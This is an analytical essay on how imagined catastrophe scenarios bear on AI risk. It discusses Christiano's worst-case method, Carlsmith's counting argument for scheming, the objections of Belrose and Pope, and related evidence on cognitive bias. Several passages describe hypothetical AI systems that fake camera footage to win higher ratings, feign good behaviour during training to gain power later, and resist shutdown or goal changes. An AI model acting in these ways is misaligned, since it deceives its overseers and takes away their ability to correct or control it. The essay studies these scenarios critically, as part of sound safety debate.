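A record of good behaviour in tests is not enough to show that a machine is safe. Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as it expects cooperation to produce more digits, and turns on them once it expects destroying them to produce more. Such a machine could pass every test that a company gave it while it was still weak.

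The company's machine may still be safe. To repair its argument, the company could show that the machine does not plan far ahead, or that it cannot tell a test from real use. The story is valuable because it shows what the company still has to establish, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the design is safe. A critic who claims that the design is dangerous must also prove it, and the same story cannot do that.

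### Christiano's worst-case method

The AI researcher Paul Christiano built a research method on this use of stories, which he describes in *My research methodology*. He wanted to find ways of training AI that would never produce a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He works in a cycle:

1. Propose a method of training.
2. Look for any plausible story in which the method produces a deceptive system of this kind.
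3. Add detail to the story, to see whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world. If it does, drop it.
4. If the story survives, revise the method or think of a new one, and start again.

In one of Christiano's examples, a machine uses cameras to observe the world and predicts what they will show after each plan it might carry out. People rate the predicted videos, and the machine picks the plans they would rate highest. The method fails in his story because the machine, which understands the world better than the people do, finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows everyone pleasant fake footage. This footage gets a better rating than any real future could. Christiano did not know whether this would ever happen, though he thought it likely eventually. He gave up on the method and looked for another because he could find nothing in the story that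 contradicted what he knew.

He next considered giving the human judges AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed, but he imagined a case in which this would fail too. The machine may have learned to predict events that no camera shows, such as what a distant computer is doing, by a process too complicated to divide into pieces that an assistant could check. The assistants then could not tell the judges about the tampering.

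In a third story, Christiano imagined a machine that predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom, so its knowledge contains no human concepts and nobody can question it about them. But when he added detail, he found that the story was impossible, because the machine would have to simulate in full detail the computer it was running on. He concluded that a less extreme version, in which the machine reasons in unfamiliar but simpler terms, could probably still happen. Adding detail to check whether a story is possible is a stricter test than many philosophers use, since they require only that their stories be conceivable.

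Christiano preferred studying the worst case to estimating the typical case because the typical case depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks will learn as they get larger. A method that works even in the worst case should work however those facts turn out. Thinking of one story in which a method fails is also quicker than finding out how it usually behaves. Some readers objected that real networks would never think in ways as simple as those in his stories. He answered that a method that fails on simple thinking is unlikely to succeed on complicated thinking.

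He estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method for which no plausible story of failure remained. He didn't expect such a method to come with a proof of safety, and he expected testing it in practice to take far more work than the theory. If every method failed, he hoped to combine the stories into an explanation of why the problem is so hard.

### Locks and bridges

Security engineers have long worked in a similar way. Christiano recalls that early researchers in modern cryptography looked for stories about how an outsider might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned these stories into exact definitions. He also compares a deceptive AI to a malicious compressed file that starts recording everything a person types once they open it. Good programmers should be able to rule this out no matter how the compression works.

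Engineers have a special reason to worry about unlikely faults when somebody may be looking for them. Suppose an electronic lock has a fault that makes it open when anyone enters one particular sequence of twelve digits. Someone who presses twelve digits at random has one chance in a trillion of opening the door, but a burglar who has studied the lock's program will open it at the first attempt. The designer of a bridge that has to withstand strong winds doesn't have this extra reason to worry, because wind doesn't search for the weakest bolt.

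An AI system can resemble the burglar even if no one meant harm. The machine in Christiano's first story searches for the plan that people will rate highest. If faking the pictures gets the best rating, a good enough search will find a plan that does so, however rare such plans are, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst case.

Reasoning from imagined disasters makes less sense when the question is whether training will produce a machine with a dangerous goal. Training searches for systems that score well, and dangerous systems are only some of those that might. Anyone who expects training to produce a dangerous one has to explain what would push it toward that result.

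### What almost any goal requires

Bostrom's 2012 paper offered part of an explanation in a second thesis, instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi has reason to stay switched on, because it can't calculate anything once it is off. It also has reason to stop people changing its goal, and to seek better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32 and that each was up to standard.

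This takes the argument beyond bare possibility, because we no longer have to guess the particular goal. But Bostrom required that the goal extend some way into the future and that the agent be capable enough to see what would help it. Weak agents, or those with rivals of similar power, may lose more than they gain by grabbing resources. He added that we could predict that a superintelligence would pursue such aims, but not which actions it would take.

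A commenter on Christiano's post argued that this shows less than it seems to. Most physically possible bridges would collapse immediately, yet newly built bridges almost always stay up because builders do not choose designs at random. Someone replied that this is true only because engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, whereas nobody can yet describe a powerful AI that would reliably be safe. Christiano himself refused to infer that trying to build useful AI would usually lead to an outcome just because pursuing almost any goal would. The reply about engineers is a good reason for caution, but not knowing how to guarantee safety does not tell us how often attempts without a guarantee will fail.

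### Counting goals

The counting argument tries to supply the missing likelihood. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines it for what he calls schemers, AI systems that do well in training because they expect this to bring them or other AIs power later on. A schemer has to understand that it is in training. It also has to care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, and believe that doing well now is a good way to serve that longer-term goal. The argument runs:

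1. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, or the reward, or something closely tied to them.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, it has the same reason to collect the coins now.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
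4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not fully accept the last step. He points out that even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Training may likewise favour one kind of system over another. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so unless we have some reason to think that training will avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that this argument is not very principled.

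Carlsmith also doubts whether scheming would work. Imagine a man who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn a fortune for charity, while a machine keeps altering his brain to make him stack better. He may well come out caring more about bricks than about charity. A schemer faces the same difficulty, because training keeps changing it while it waits. It must also keep checking whether its chance has come, which takes thinking that an honest system doesn't need to do. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed systems that are advanced enough to scheme and trained by ordinary methods.

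A related argument holds that training tends to produce simple systems, and that schemers can have simpler goals because almost any goal will do. Carlsmith thinks the difference in simplicity would be tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion adjustable numbers devotes one per cent of them to 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model. Any capable model will need such concepts anyway to understand the world, so a goal of being honest would take up hardly any more of it than a goal of making paperclips.

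### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would wrongly lead us to expect nearly every neural network to overfit, which means getting its training examples right but failing on new ones. This follows from counting because far more mathematical functions behave this way than give right answers everywhere.

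One network learned to add four-digit numbers after researchers trained it on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of possible ways to answer all 100 million sums while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways give mostly wrong answers to the remaining sums, yet networks trained on the problem do learn to add pairs outside their training data.

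Bad networks, which fit their training examples but fail on new ones, are also easy to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored under 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Many of these lay close to the good network that ordinary training produced, which scored 98.5 per cent.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. But we can divide outcomes up in different ways. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The question of how likely the line is to be longer than a side of the triangle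 has no answer until we specify how to choose the line. The chance is a third if we choose the line's two ends at random, a half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and a quarter if we choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

The same problem arises for goals. We need a way of counting goals before we can say that most are bad. We also need a reason to think that training picks among goals roughly as we counted them before we can say that it will probably produce a bad one. Belrose and Pope find no such reason, and put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

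They go further and question whether AI systems have goals that anyone could count. On their view, a system learns many habits of behaviour, which people describe as a goal when convenient. Carlsmith replied that this leaves out how goals can explain behaviour. A man buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. If AI systems come to plan as people do, their goals may explain their behaviour just as well.

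### Replies to the objection

Some readers of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that the overfitting example should count settings of a network's internal numbers, not functions. Training adjusts these numbers, and many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so we should expect networks to generalise, which they do. But this repair changes the argument. As one reader pointed out, once we give the possibilities different weights, the conclusion depends mainly on the weights and the counting adds little. For example, if a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, we can be confident that its bias is close to 60 per cent, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong, because some guesses are far better supported than others.

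Another reply seems stronger. An overfitted network fails on new problems, but a schemer would solve them correctly for as long as it wanted people to trust it. The discovery that networks generalise is therefore poor evidence against schemers.

Carlsmith made a similar point by continuing the story of Bob. Suppose the town also has far more cinemas than golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing. We would have been wrong to expect him at the cinema, but we have learned little about where he eats. Likewise, the fact that training avoids overfitting is evidence about scheming only if training avoids both for the same reason. Carlsmith said he would gladly give counting arguments less attention if someone showed that the reason is the same, because they are meant only for when we have nothing better to go on.

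One reader of the essay cited some evidence about which goals training produces. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the program learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin around in a couple of per cent of the training games, the problem went away. The first result is what the counting argument would lead us to expect, since the wrong goal fitted the original training. But countless other wrong goals fitted the altered training, and the program learned none of them. This program was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment does not show whether a more advanced one would.

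*Counting arguments in AI safety* compares the selection of goals to evolution. Of all the sets of genes that would produce something as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most would produce a useless blob of brain. Yet clever animals very often have legs, because natural selection favours legs. We do not know how hard it is to train AI so that goodwill towards people is as common as legs are among animals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* concludes that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works. This seems right. Counting shows that we cannot take a good goal for granted, but it cannot justify choosing between estimates of 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

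### Predicting the end without the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, make a much more confident claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*), everybody on Earth will die, and they think this can be foreseen. On the book's website, they say an AI would pursue something other than what its makers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training, which is the idea behind the counting argument.

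The book contains a detailed story of how AI might kill everyone. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, concedes that any particular story soon becomes very unlikely, since each choice the authors make in telling it could have gone another way. But it holds that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it when many paths lead to the same place. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of the book's examples. Nobody knows which lottery numbers you will choose or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but the ice will melt.

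This is a good answer to critics who attack a scenario one detail at a time. A bank with forty unlocked doors is not safe just because a burglar is unlikely to use any particular one. But in both of the book's examples, we know how to judge how likely the different paths are. The lottery's organisers designed the draw to give every ticket the same small chance. Physicists can use a well-tested theory to calculate what proportion of the ways the molecules could move would leave the ice frozen, and they have also seen ice melt many times. We have no comparable theory of the goals that training produces, and no observations of a superintelligence.

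Having many stories also helps less if they all depend on the same assumption. If every story in which humanity dies begins with a superintelligence whose goals conflict with our survival, then the chance that any of them comes true is no higher than the chance that such a superintelligence arises. Belrose and Pope dispute this assumption, and adding more stories about what happens afterwards does not support it.

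Critics of the book have noticed its lack of evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls its case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could disprove. An argument from imagined cases can still show that nobody has established that a superintelligence would be safe, and many people would oppose building one for that reason alone. To show that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to know much more about what training does.

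## The case that imagined disasters distract from likelihood

Many people tell stories about AI catastrophe without claiming, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that one is almost certain. Critics still object to these stories, and their three complaints are easy to confuse. Suppose a television drama shows a dam bursting above a real town. One resident complains that the drama doesn't show how likely the dam is to burst. Another complains that her neighbours now think a burst is more likely, though they have learned nothing new about the dam. A third complains that the council has spent all year discussing the dam while people keep dying at a dangerous road crossing.

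Any of these residents could be right even if the others are wrong. An engineer has to inspect the dam to find out how likely a burst is. A researcher can find out whether the drama changed people's minds only by comparing viewers with people who did not watch it. Only the council's minutes and accounts can show whether the dam took time and money from the crossing.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made all three complaints about AI. The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with "actual risks", and compared talk of extinction to a magician's trick for drawing attention away from the real issues.

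### When the "if" disappears

The complaint about likelihood is older than the current debate. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) discussed nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, and devices that might one day extend human minds and lives. He noticed that many arguments about them start with a technology that might be possible, stop treating it as hypothetical, and end with something we must do now.

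In one of Nordmann's examples, if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He accepted that question, but objected when it turned into the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Another example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. In 2002 the devices could transmit 2 bits of information a minute, and by 2006 they could transmit 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nobody at the workshop seems to have given a reason to expect that it would. Nordmann also doubted that controlling a device by concentrating was a step towards transmitting thoughts at all.

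Nordmann objected to conditionals about the future only when people skipped the question of whether the condition would come true. He had no such objection to the claim that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if current warming continued. People who made that claim went on to ask whether the warming was real and whether anyone could stop it, and nobody drew up an ethics for life under water. He also warned against confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can build, the latter being a further step from the possible to the probable.

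Nordmann accused Bostrom of this kind of reasoning about AI. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that we should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann took him to be inferring that the two outcomes were equally probable. That is unfair, because Bostrom asked his readers only to consider the possibility. But our inability to rule out such machines would not have supported an estimate of how likely they were, if Bostrom had given one.

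Hope can produce the same mistake as fear. In *High hopes and automatic escalators*, Holm and Takala describe people who suspect that a line of research will lead to a cure for cancer and then ask everyone to accept its costs as if the cure were certain. They point out that these enthusiasts would not be impressed by the same argument for homeopathy.

### Thinking about unlikely things

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work was heading, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. In her view, ethicists should ask where their attention would do the most good, which is not always on the most likely events. Someone who weighs costs and benefits will prepare even for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds,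 and Smart Machines* adds that speculative thinking can raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

Later events partly support Roache. In 2007 Nordmann treated human-level AI by 2050 as too incredible to deserve ethical attention. Few people would be so dismissive now, and a society that waits until a technology is credible may have little time left to think about it. However, Roache's reply concerns whether to discuss unlikely events. It does not show that a story about an event is evidence that the event is likely, and anyone who weighs benefits against drawbacks as she recommends will still need to estimate that likelihood.

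Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. He suggests that we should accept no more risk from AI that might threaten the whole species than we do in commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights.

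Price's limit is very low. Even if the chance of scheming were a hundred times smaller than the 0.1 per cent that Belrose and Pope allow, it would still be a hundred times that limit, although scheming need not end in disaster. So calling the danger unlikely is not enough to justify setting it aside.

The obvious objection is that such a rule would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a big enough disaster. Price answers that the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He relies on the judgement of leading AI scientists, just as the managers should have relied on the shuttle's engineers, so his argument is only as good as those scientists' estimates. They can't draw on data about a superintelligence the way the engineers could draw on data about how cold affected the seals.

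### Ranking the scenarios

In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the technology writer Erik J. Larson goes further than Nordmann. He argues that we learn less about AI from thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser than about our own intuitions and fears. But he accepts that imagined cases have served science well. A falling apple, for instance, led Newton to ask whether the force that pulled it down also held the Moon in orbit.

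Newton could check his answer against the Moon's actual path, but nobody can yet make a similar check for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Larson's point is therefore fair as a complaint about likelihood. But the story can still serve as a counterexample, because that use does not depend on anyone's fears.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, tried in September 2026 to say which stories are likelier than others. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, he ranked five of them from least to most probable:

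1. A superintelligence kills us by some means that we are not clever enough to imagine.
2. A superintelligence turns us into paperclips.
3. A superintelligence makes and releases a new virus.
4. AI starts a nuclear war, perhaps by giving the military false information.
5. AI destroys jobs, spreads misinformation and replaces human relationships, until society breaks down and can no longer support human life.

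His reasons come from outside the stories. Anyone who wanted to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters blocking construction. Viruses that spread easily tend to kill fewer of the people they infect. Nuclear stockpiles have shrunk, though he thinks they could still kill perhaps half of humanity, mostly through famine.

Some of these reasons are better than others. Walsh's reply to the paperclip story works only if ordinary obstacles, such as the need for planning permission, would also stop a machine that was trying to get round them, and a machine that was good at deceiving people might succeed. But comparing the likelihood of the scenarios requires facts about courts, viruses and warheads, which the scenarios do not supply.

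Walsh ranks the scenarios by likelihood but gives no probabilities of his own. His ranking would be the same whether the most likely scenario had a one in five chance or one in five million, so a government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend. He mentions that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. To use that estimate, a government would need to know where it came from and have reason to trust it.

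Walsh also says that his list runs roughly from the vaguest story to the most precise. A vague description is usually likelier than a precise one, because it covers more possibilities. His order of likelihood can still be right, because "by some means that we cannot imagine" excludes the other four ways of dying. But people often mistakenly find a detailed story more believable than a vague one.

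### Imagining an election

Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked 97 students to imagine the result. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports that the students who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, although none of the students had learned anything about the voters.

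Carroll explained this by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, he drew on Neisser's suggestion that imagining an object and seeing it involve similar mental processes. In his other experiment, about a college football team, students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

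Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues asked students to imagine catching a made-up disease. Some read that it caused headaches and aching muscles, which are easy to picture, and after imagining it they thought they were more likely to catch it. Others had to imagine vague disorientation and an inflamed liver. They found this difficult, and afterwards they rated the disease as less likely than did students who had only read about it.

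If stories about AI work in the same way, people will overestimate the likelihood of vivid dangers and underestimate that of dull ones. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that the stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make it easy to talk about very powerful AI, when the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. A planet covered in paperclip factories is much easier to picture than a slow loss of trust in the news.

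### Adding a detail

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a test of how detail affects forecasts. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow.

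An invasion and a suspension of relations together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both includes a suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for both events and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the story more convincing because it gave the two governments a reason to break off relations.

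Details may also make a story about AI more persuasive while making it less likely. A reader who cannot see why a machine would harm anyone may be persuaded by a story with a factory, a badly chosen goal and an engineer who tries to switch the machine off. Each detail explains the next, but all of them have to occur for the story to come true.

The added detail more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, but the error was small in absolute terms because both groups still thought the event very unlikely. No forecaster gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one version of the question. Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of people gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When they asked instead how many of 100 men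 fitted each description, only 25 per cent made this error. A reader of an AI scenario could likewise ask how many of 100 possible futures would include every step.

There is good evidence that a story can make an event seem likelier without giving anyone a reason to think it is. But these experiments don't show that people overestimate the danger from AI. A vivid story might bring someone whose estimate was too low closer to the truth, though only by luck.

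### What people worry about after reading the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Nobody took part in more than one.

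Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

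The table shows the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for headlines about catastrophe. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses. They preregistered 69, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
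| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Participants who read about catastrophe became slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause one. Carroll's students shifted in a similar way, although imagining Carter's victory gave them no information. The participants may have had a better reason to shift, because a headline reporting that scientists are worried is some evidence of danger.

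In most comparisons, ratings of immediate harms rose a little or did not clearly change, though they should have fallen if catastrophe crowded out other concerns. The exception was a 0.42-point fall in how serious people thought those harms would be, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. In that study, people in every group, including those who had just read about catastrophe, thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

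The paper's title is a little too confident, since the study could have missed a small effect and one of its results did suggest one. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes described her and Gilardi's findings more carefully and fairly, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that stories of extinction do not hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such stories have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking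 for effective messages, which need not describe the greatest risk.

### Committees and budgets

Someone filling in a questionnaire can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, because raising one rating doesn't require lowering another. But a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to take a day from one subject to give it to another. Nordmann had this kind of limit in mind when he called ethical concern a scarce resource. The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might affect them differently.

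Some politicians share his worry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords did not rule out catastrophe but thought fears for human existence were exaggerated. The committee warned that these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The paper adds that it matters whose fears receive attention, because rich countries may try to prevent future suffering while ignoring people in poorer countries who are suffering now.

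We can check whether this distraction happens by looking at what governments and donors did. Talk of extinction became much more common in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks.

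The British government's AI safety summit in November fits the complaint better. Three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

None of this settles whether imagined disasters are a distraction, because nobody knows what Biden, the Ford Foundation or the British government would have done if the public had never heard of AI extinction. The foundation might have given more, or it might have given less if alarm about the distant future drew donors' attention to AI in general. Price thinks that governments should deal with both kinds of risk together, since they need many of the same rules and institutions for each. That is sensible where one rule serves both purposes, such as a duty to report accidents,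 but a committee still has to decide how to divide its ten days between the two kinds of risk.

### Driverless cars and runaway trams

Trolley dilemmas for driverless cars have attracted all three complaints, although they involve no superintelligence. They are based on a case the British philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967, in which the driver of a runaway tram can let it hit five people on the track ahead or steer it onto another track, where it will hit one. Philosophers have since often varied the details to find out what makes it right or wrong to sacrifice one person for several.

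Edmond Awad and colleagues put dilemmas of this kind to the public on a website and reported the answers in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors saw a car with failed brakes that had to either continue or swerve, killing different people or animals in each case. The researchers varied nine things, including how many would die, how old they were, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians crossing against the lights. Because they combined these at random, they could estimate how much each mattered by itself.

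The Moral Machine experiment collected nearly 40 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. Visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. This preference was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Taiwan.

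Many visitors were young men with a university education, so the 40 million decisions do not represent world opinion. Even a perfect poll would show only what people prefer. A German government commission had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not use age to choose whom to hit. The fact that most people would spare the young does not show that the commission was wrong.

Critics' more basic objection is that cars will hardly ever face such a choice. For the choice to arise, the car has to be unable to stop but still able to steer, and it has to know who is in front of it and what will happen to them. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich recommends studying ordinary situations instead, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic.

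In these situations, a car manages risk by adjusting its speed and the room it leaves, when it is uncertain whether anyone will be hurt. The engineer Noah Goodall argued in 2016 that designers of driverless cars should think in terms of risk management. A car that moves away from a cyclist may come closer to a lorry, which shifts some danger from one person to another even if there is no crash.

Geoff Keeling answers the critics in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He accepts that such collisions may be very rare, but he denies that this matters, because the dilemmas test moral principles rather than predict accidents. Suppose someone proposes that a car should always protect its passengers. This principle would require a car to kill five children on the pavement to save its owner from a broken arm, so it is unacceptable as it stands, even if such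 a case will probably never happen.

Like Putnam's argument, Keeling's defence works well only against general claims, such as claims about what a car should always do. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, points out that an extreme example tests a moral theory only if the theory is supposed to hold in extreme circumstances, and that this assumption needs justification. Someone who offers a rule of thumb for ordinary traffic could reasonably reply that brakes rarely fail in front of a row of children.

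A principle that survives the test also doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, makes this point about an imaginary pill that cures tiredness and is completely safe. Asking whether a surgeon should have to take it can teach us something about what surgeons owe their patients, but it can't teach us what to tell surgeons about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and works better for some people than for others.

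Suppose engineers are considering a rule that every car should keep half a metre further from cyclists. They estimate that each year the rule would save 20 cyclists but cause five more deaths in collisions with oncoming traffic. The rule would trade some lives for others, even if no single car ever had to be steered towards one person to avoid another. A trolley dilemma can help the engineers decide whether it is acceptable to cause five deaths to prevent 20, but the numbers have to come from crash records and road tests. If those showed that the rule would save five people and kill 20, the same principle would count against it.

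## When a possibility tells us something about risk

Engineers who are deciding how far a car should keep from cyclists can at least consult crash records. Nobody has records for a machine that does not exist yet, so people who argue about such machines often have little to go on except the claim that something may happen. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a conclusion about what to do from the bare possibility that an action will have a certain result. He was writing about nanotechnology, and he described a negative form and a positive one:

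- A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so we should not do A.
- A can lead to B, and B would be good, so we should do A.

Some arguments of this kind are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because the devices may turn out years later to be poisonous. This argument is much weaker, because the devices may also cure people better than existing treatments do, while the visitor has nothing comparable to gain by pulling the trigger.

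The main trouble with mere possibility arguments is that anyone can produce as many of them as they like. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could the failure to take it. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities someone has already mentioned, and against picking the ones that support what we already think.

### Hansson's five steps

Hansson later proposed a procedure for assessing these arguments:

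1. Look for other mere possibility arguments, especially ones that point the opposite way.
2. Use science to refute them or make them more definite.
3. Apply two tests of symmetry, which bring out whether an argument would work just as well for the other side.
4. Weigh how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from the futures it might lead to, and find an option that would be defensible.

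One argument against building a superintelligence is that it may escape our control and kill everyone. An opposing possibility is easy to find. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could also protect us from other dangers, so someone might say we should build one because it may save everyone from, say, an artificial virus.

Science can sometimes replace a bare possibility with a probability. A smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him can reply that newspapers say the same about eggs, but that reply no longer works once he learns that smoking kills about half of smokers early. Science can also rule a possibility out. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning against the production of polywater, a supposed form of water that might convert all the water on Earth into more of itself. Scientists soon showed that polywater didn't exist. Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of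 Technological Risk* that if everyone had heeded the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments, and we might still not know that polywater isn't real.

Scientists have not yet done either for the two arguments about superintelligence. They can test parts of the arguments on existing systems, such as whether a program will deceive people who try to correct it, or how much it helps people design a vaccine. But nobody can test a superintelligence without building one, and if the warning is right, the test could cause the disaster.

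To apply the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Hansson's example is a flying robot the size of an insect. Armies might use it to attack each other, but they might also use it to gather intelligence, which could prevent wars if each side had a better idea of what the other was doing. Similarly, a superintelligence may kill everyone or save everyone. If we know only that both outcomes are possible, they cancel out, and anyone who wants to rely on one of them needs some evidence for it.

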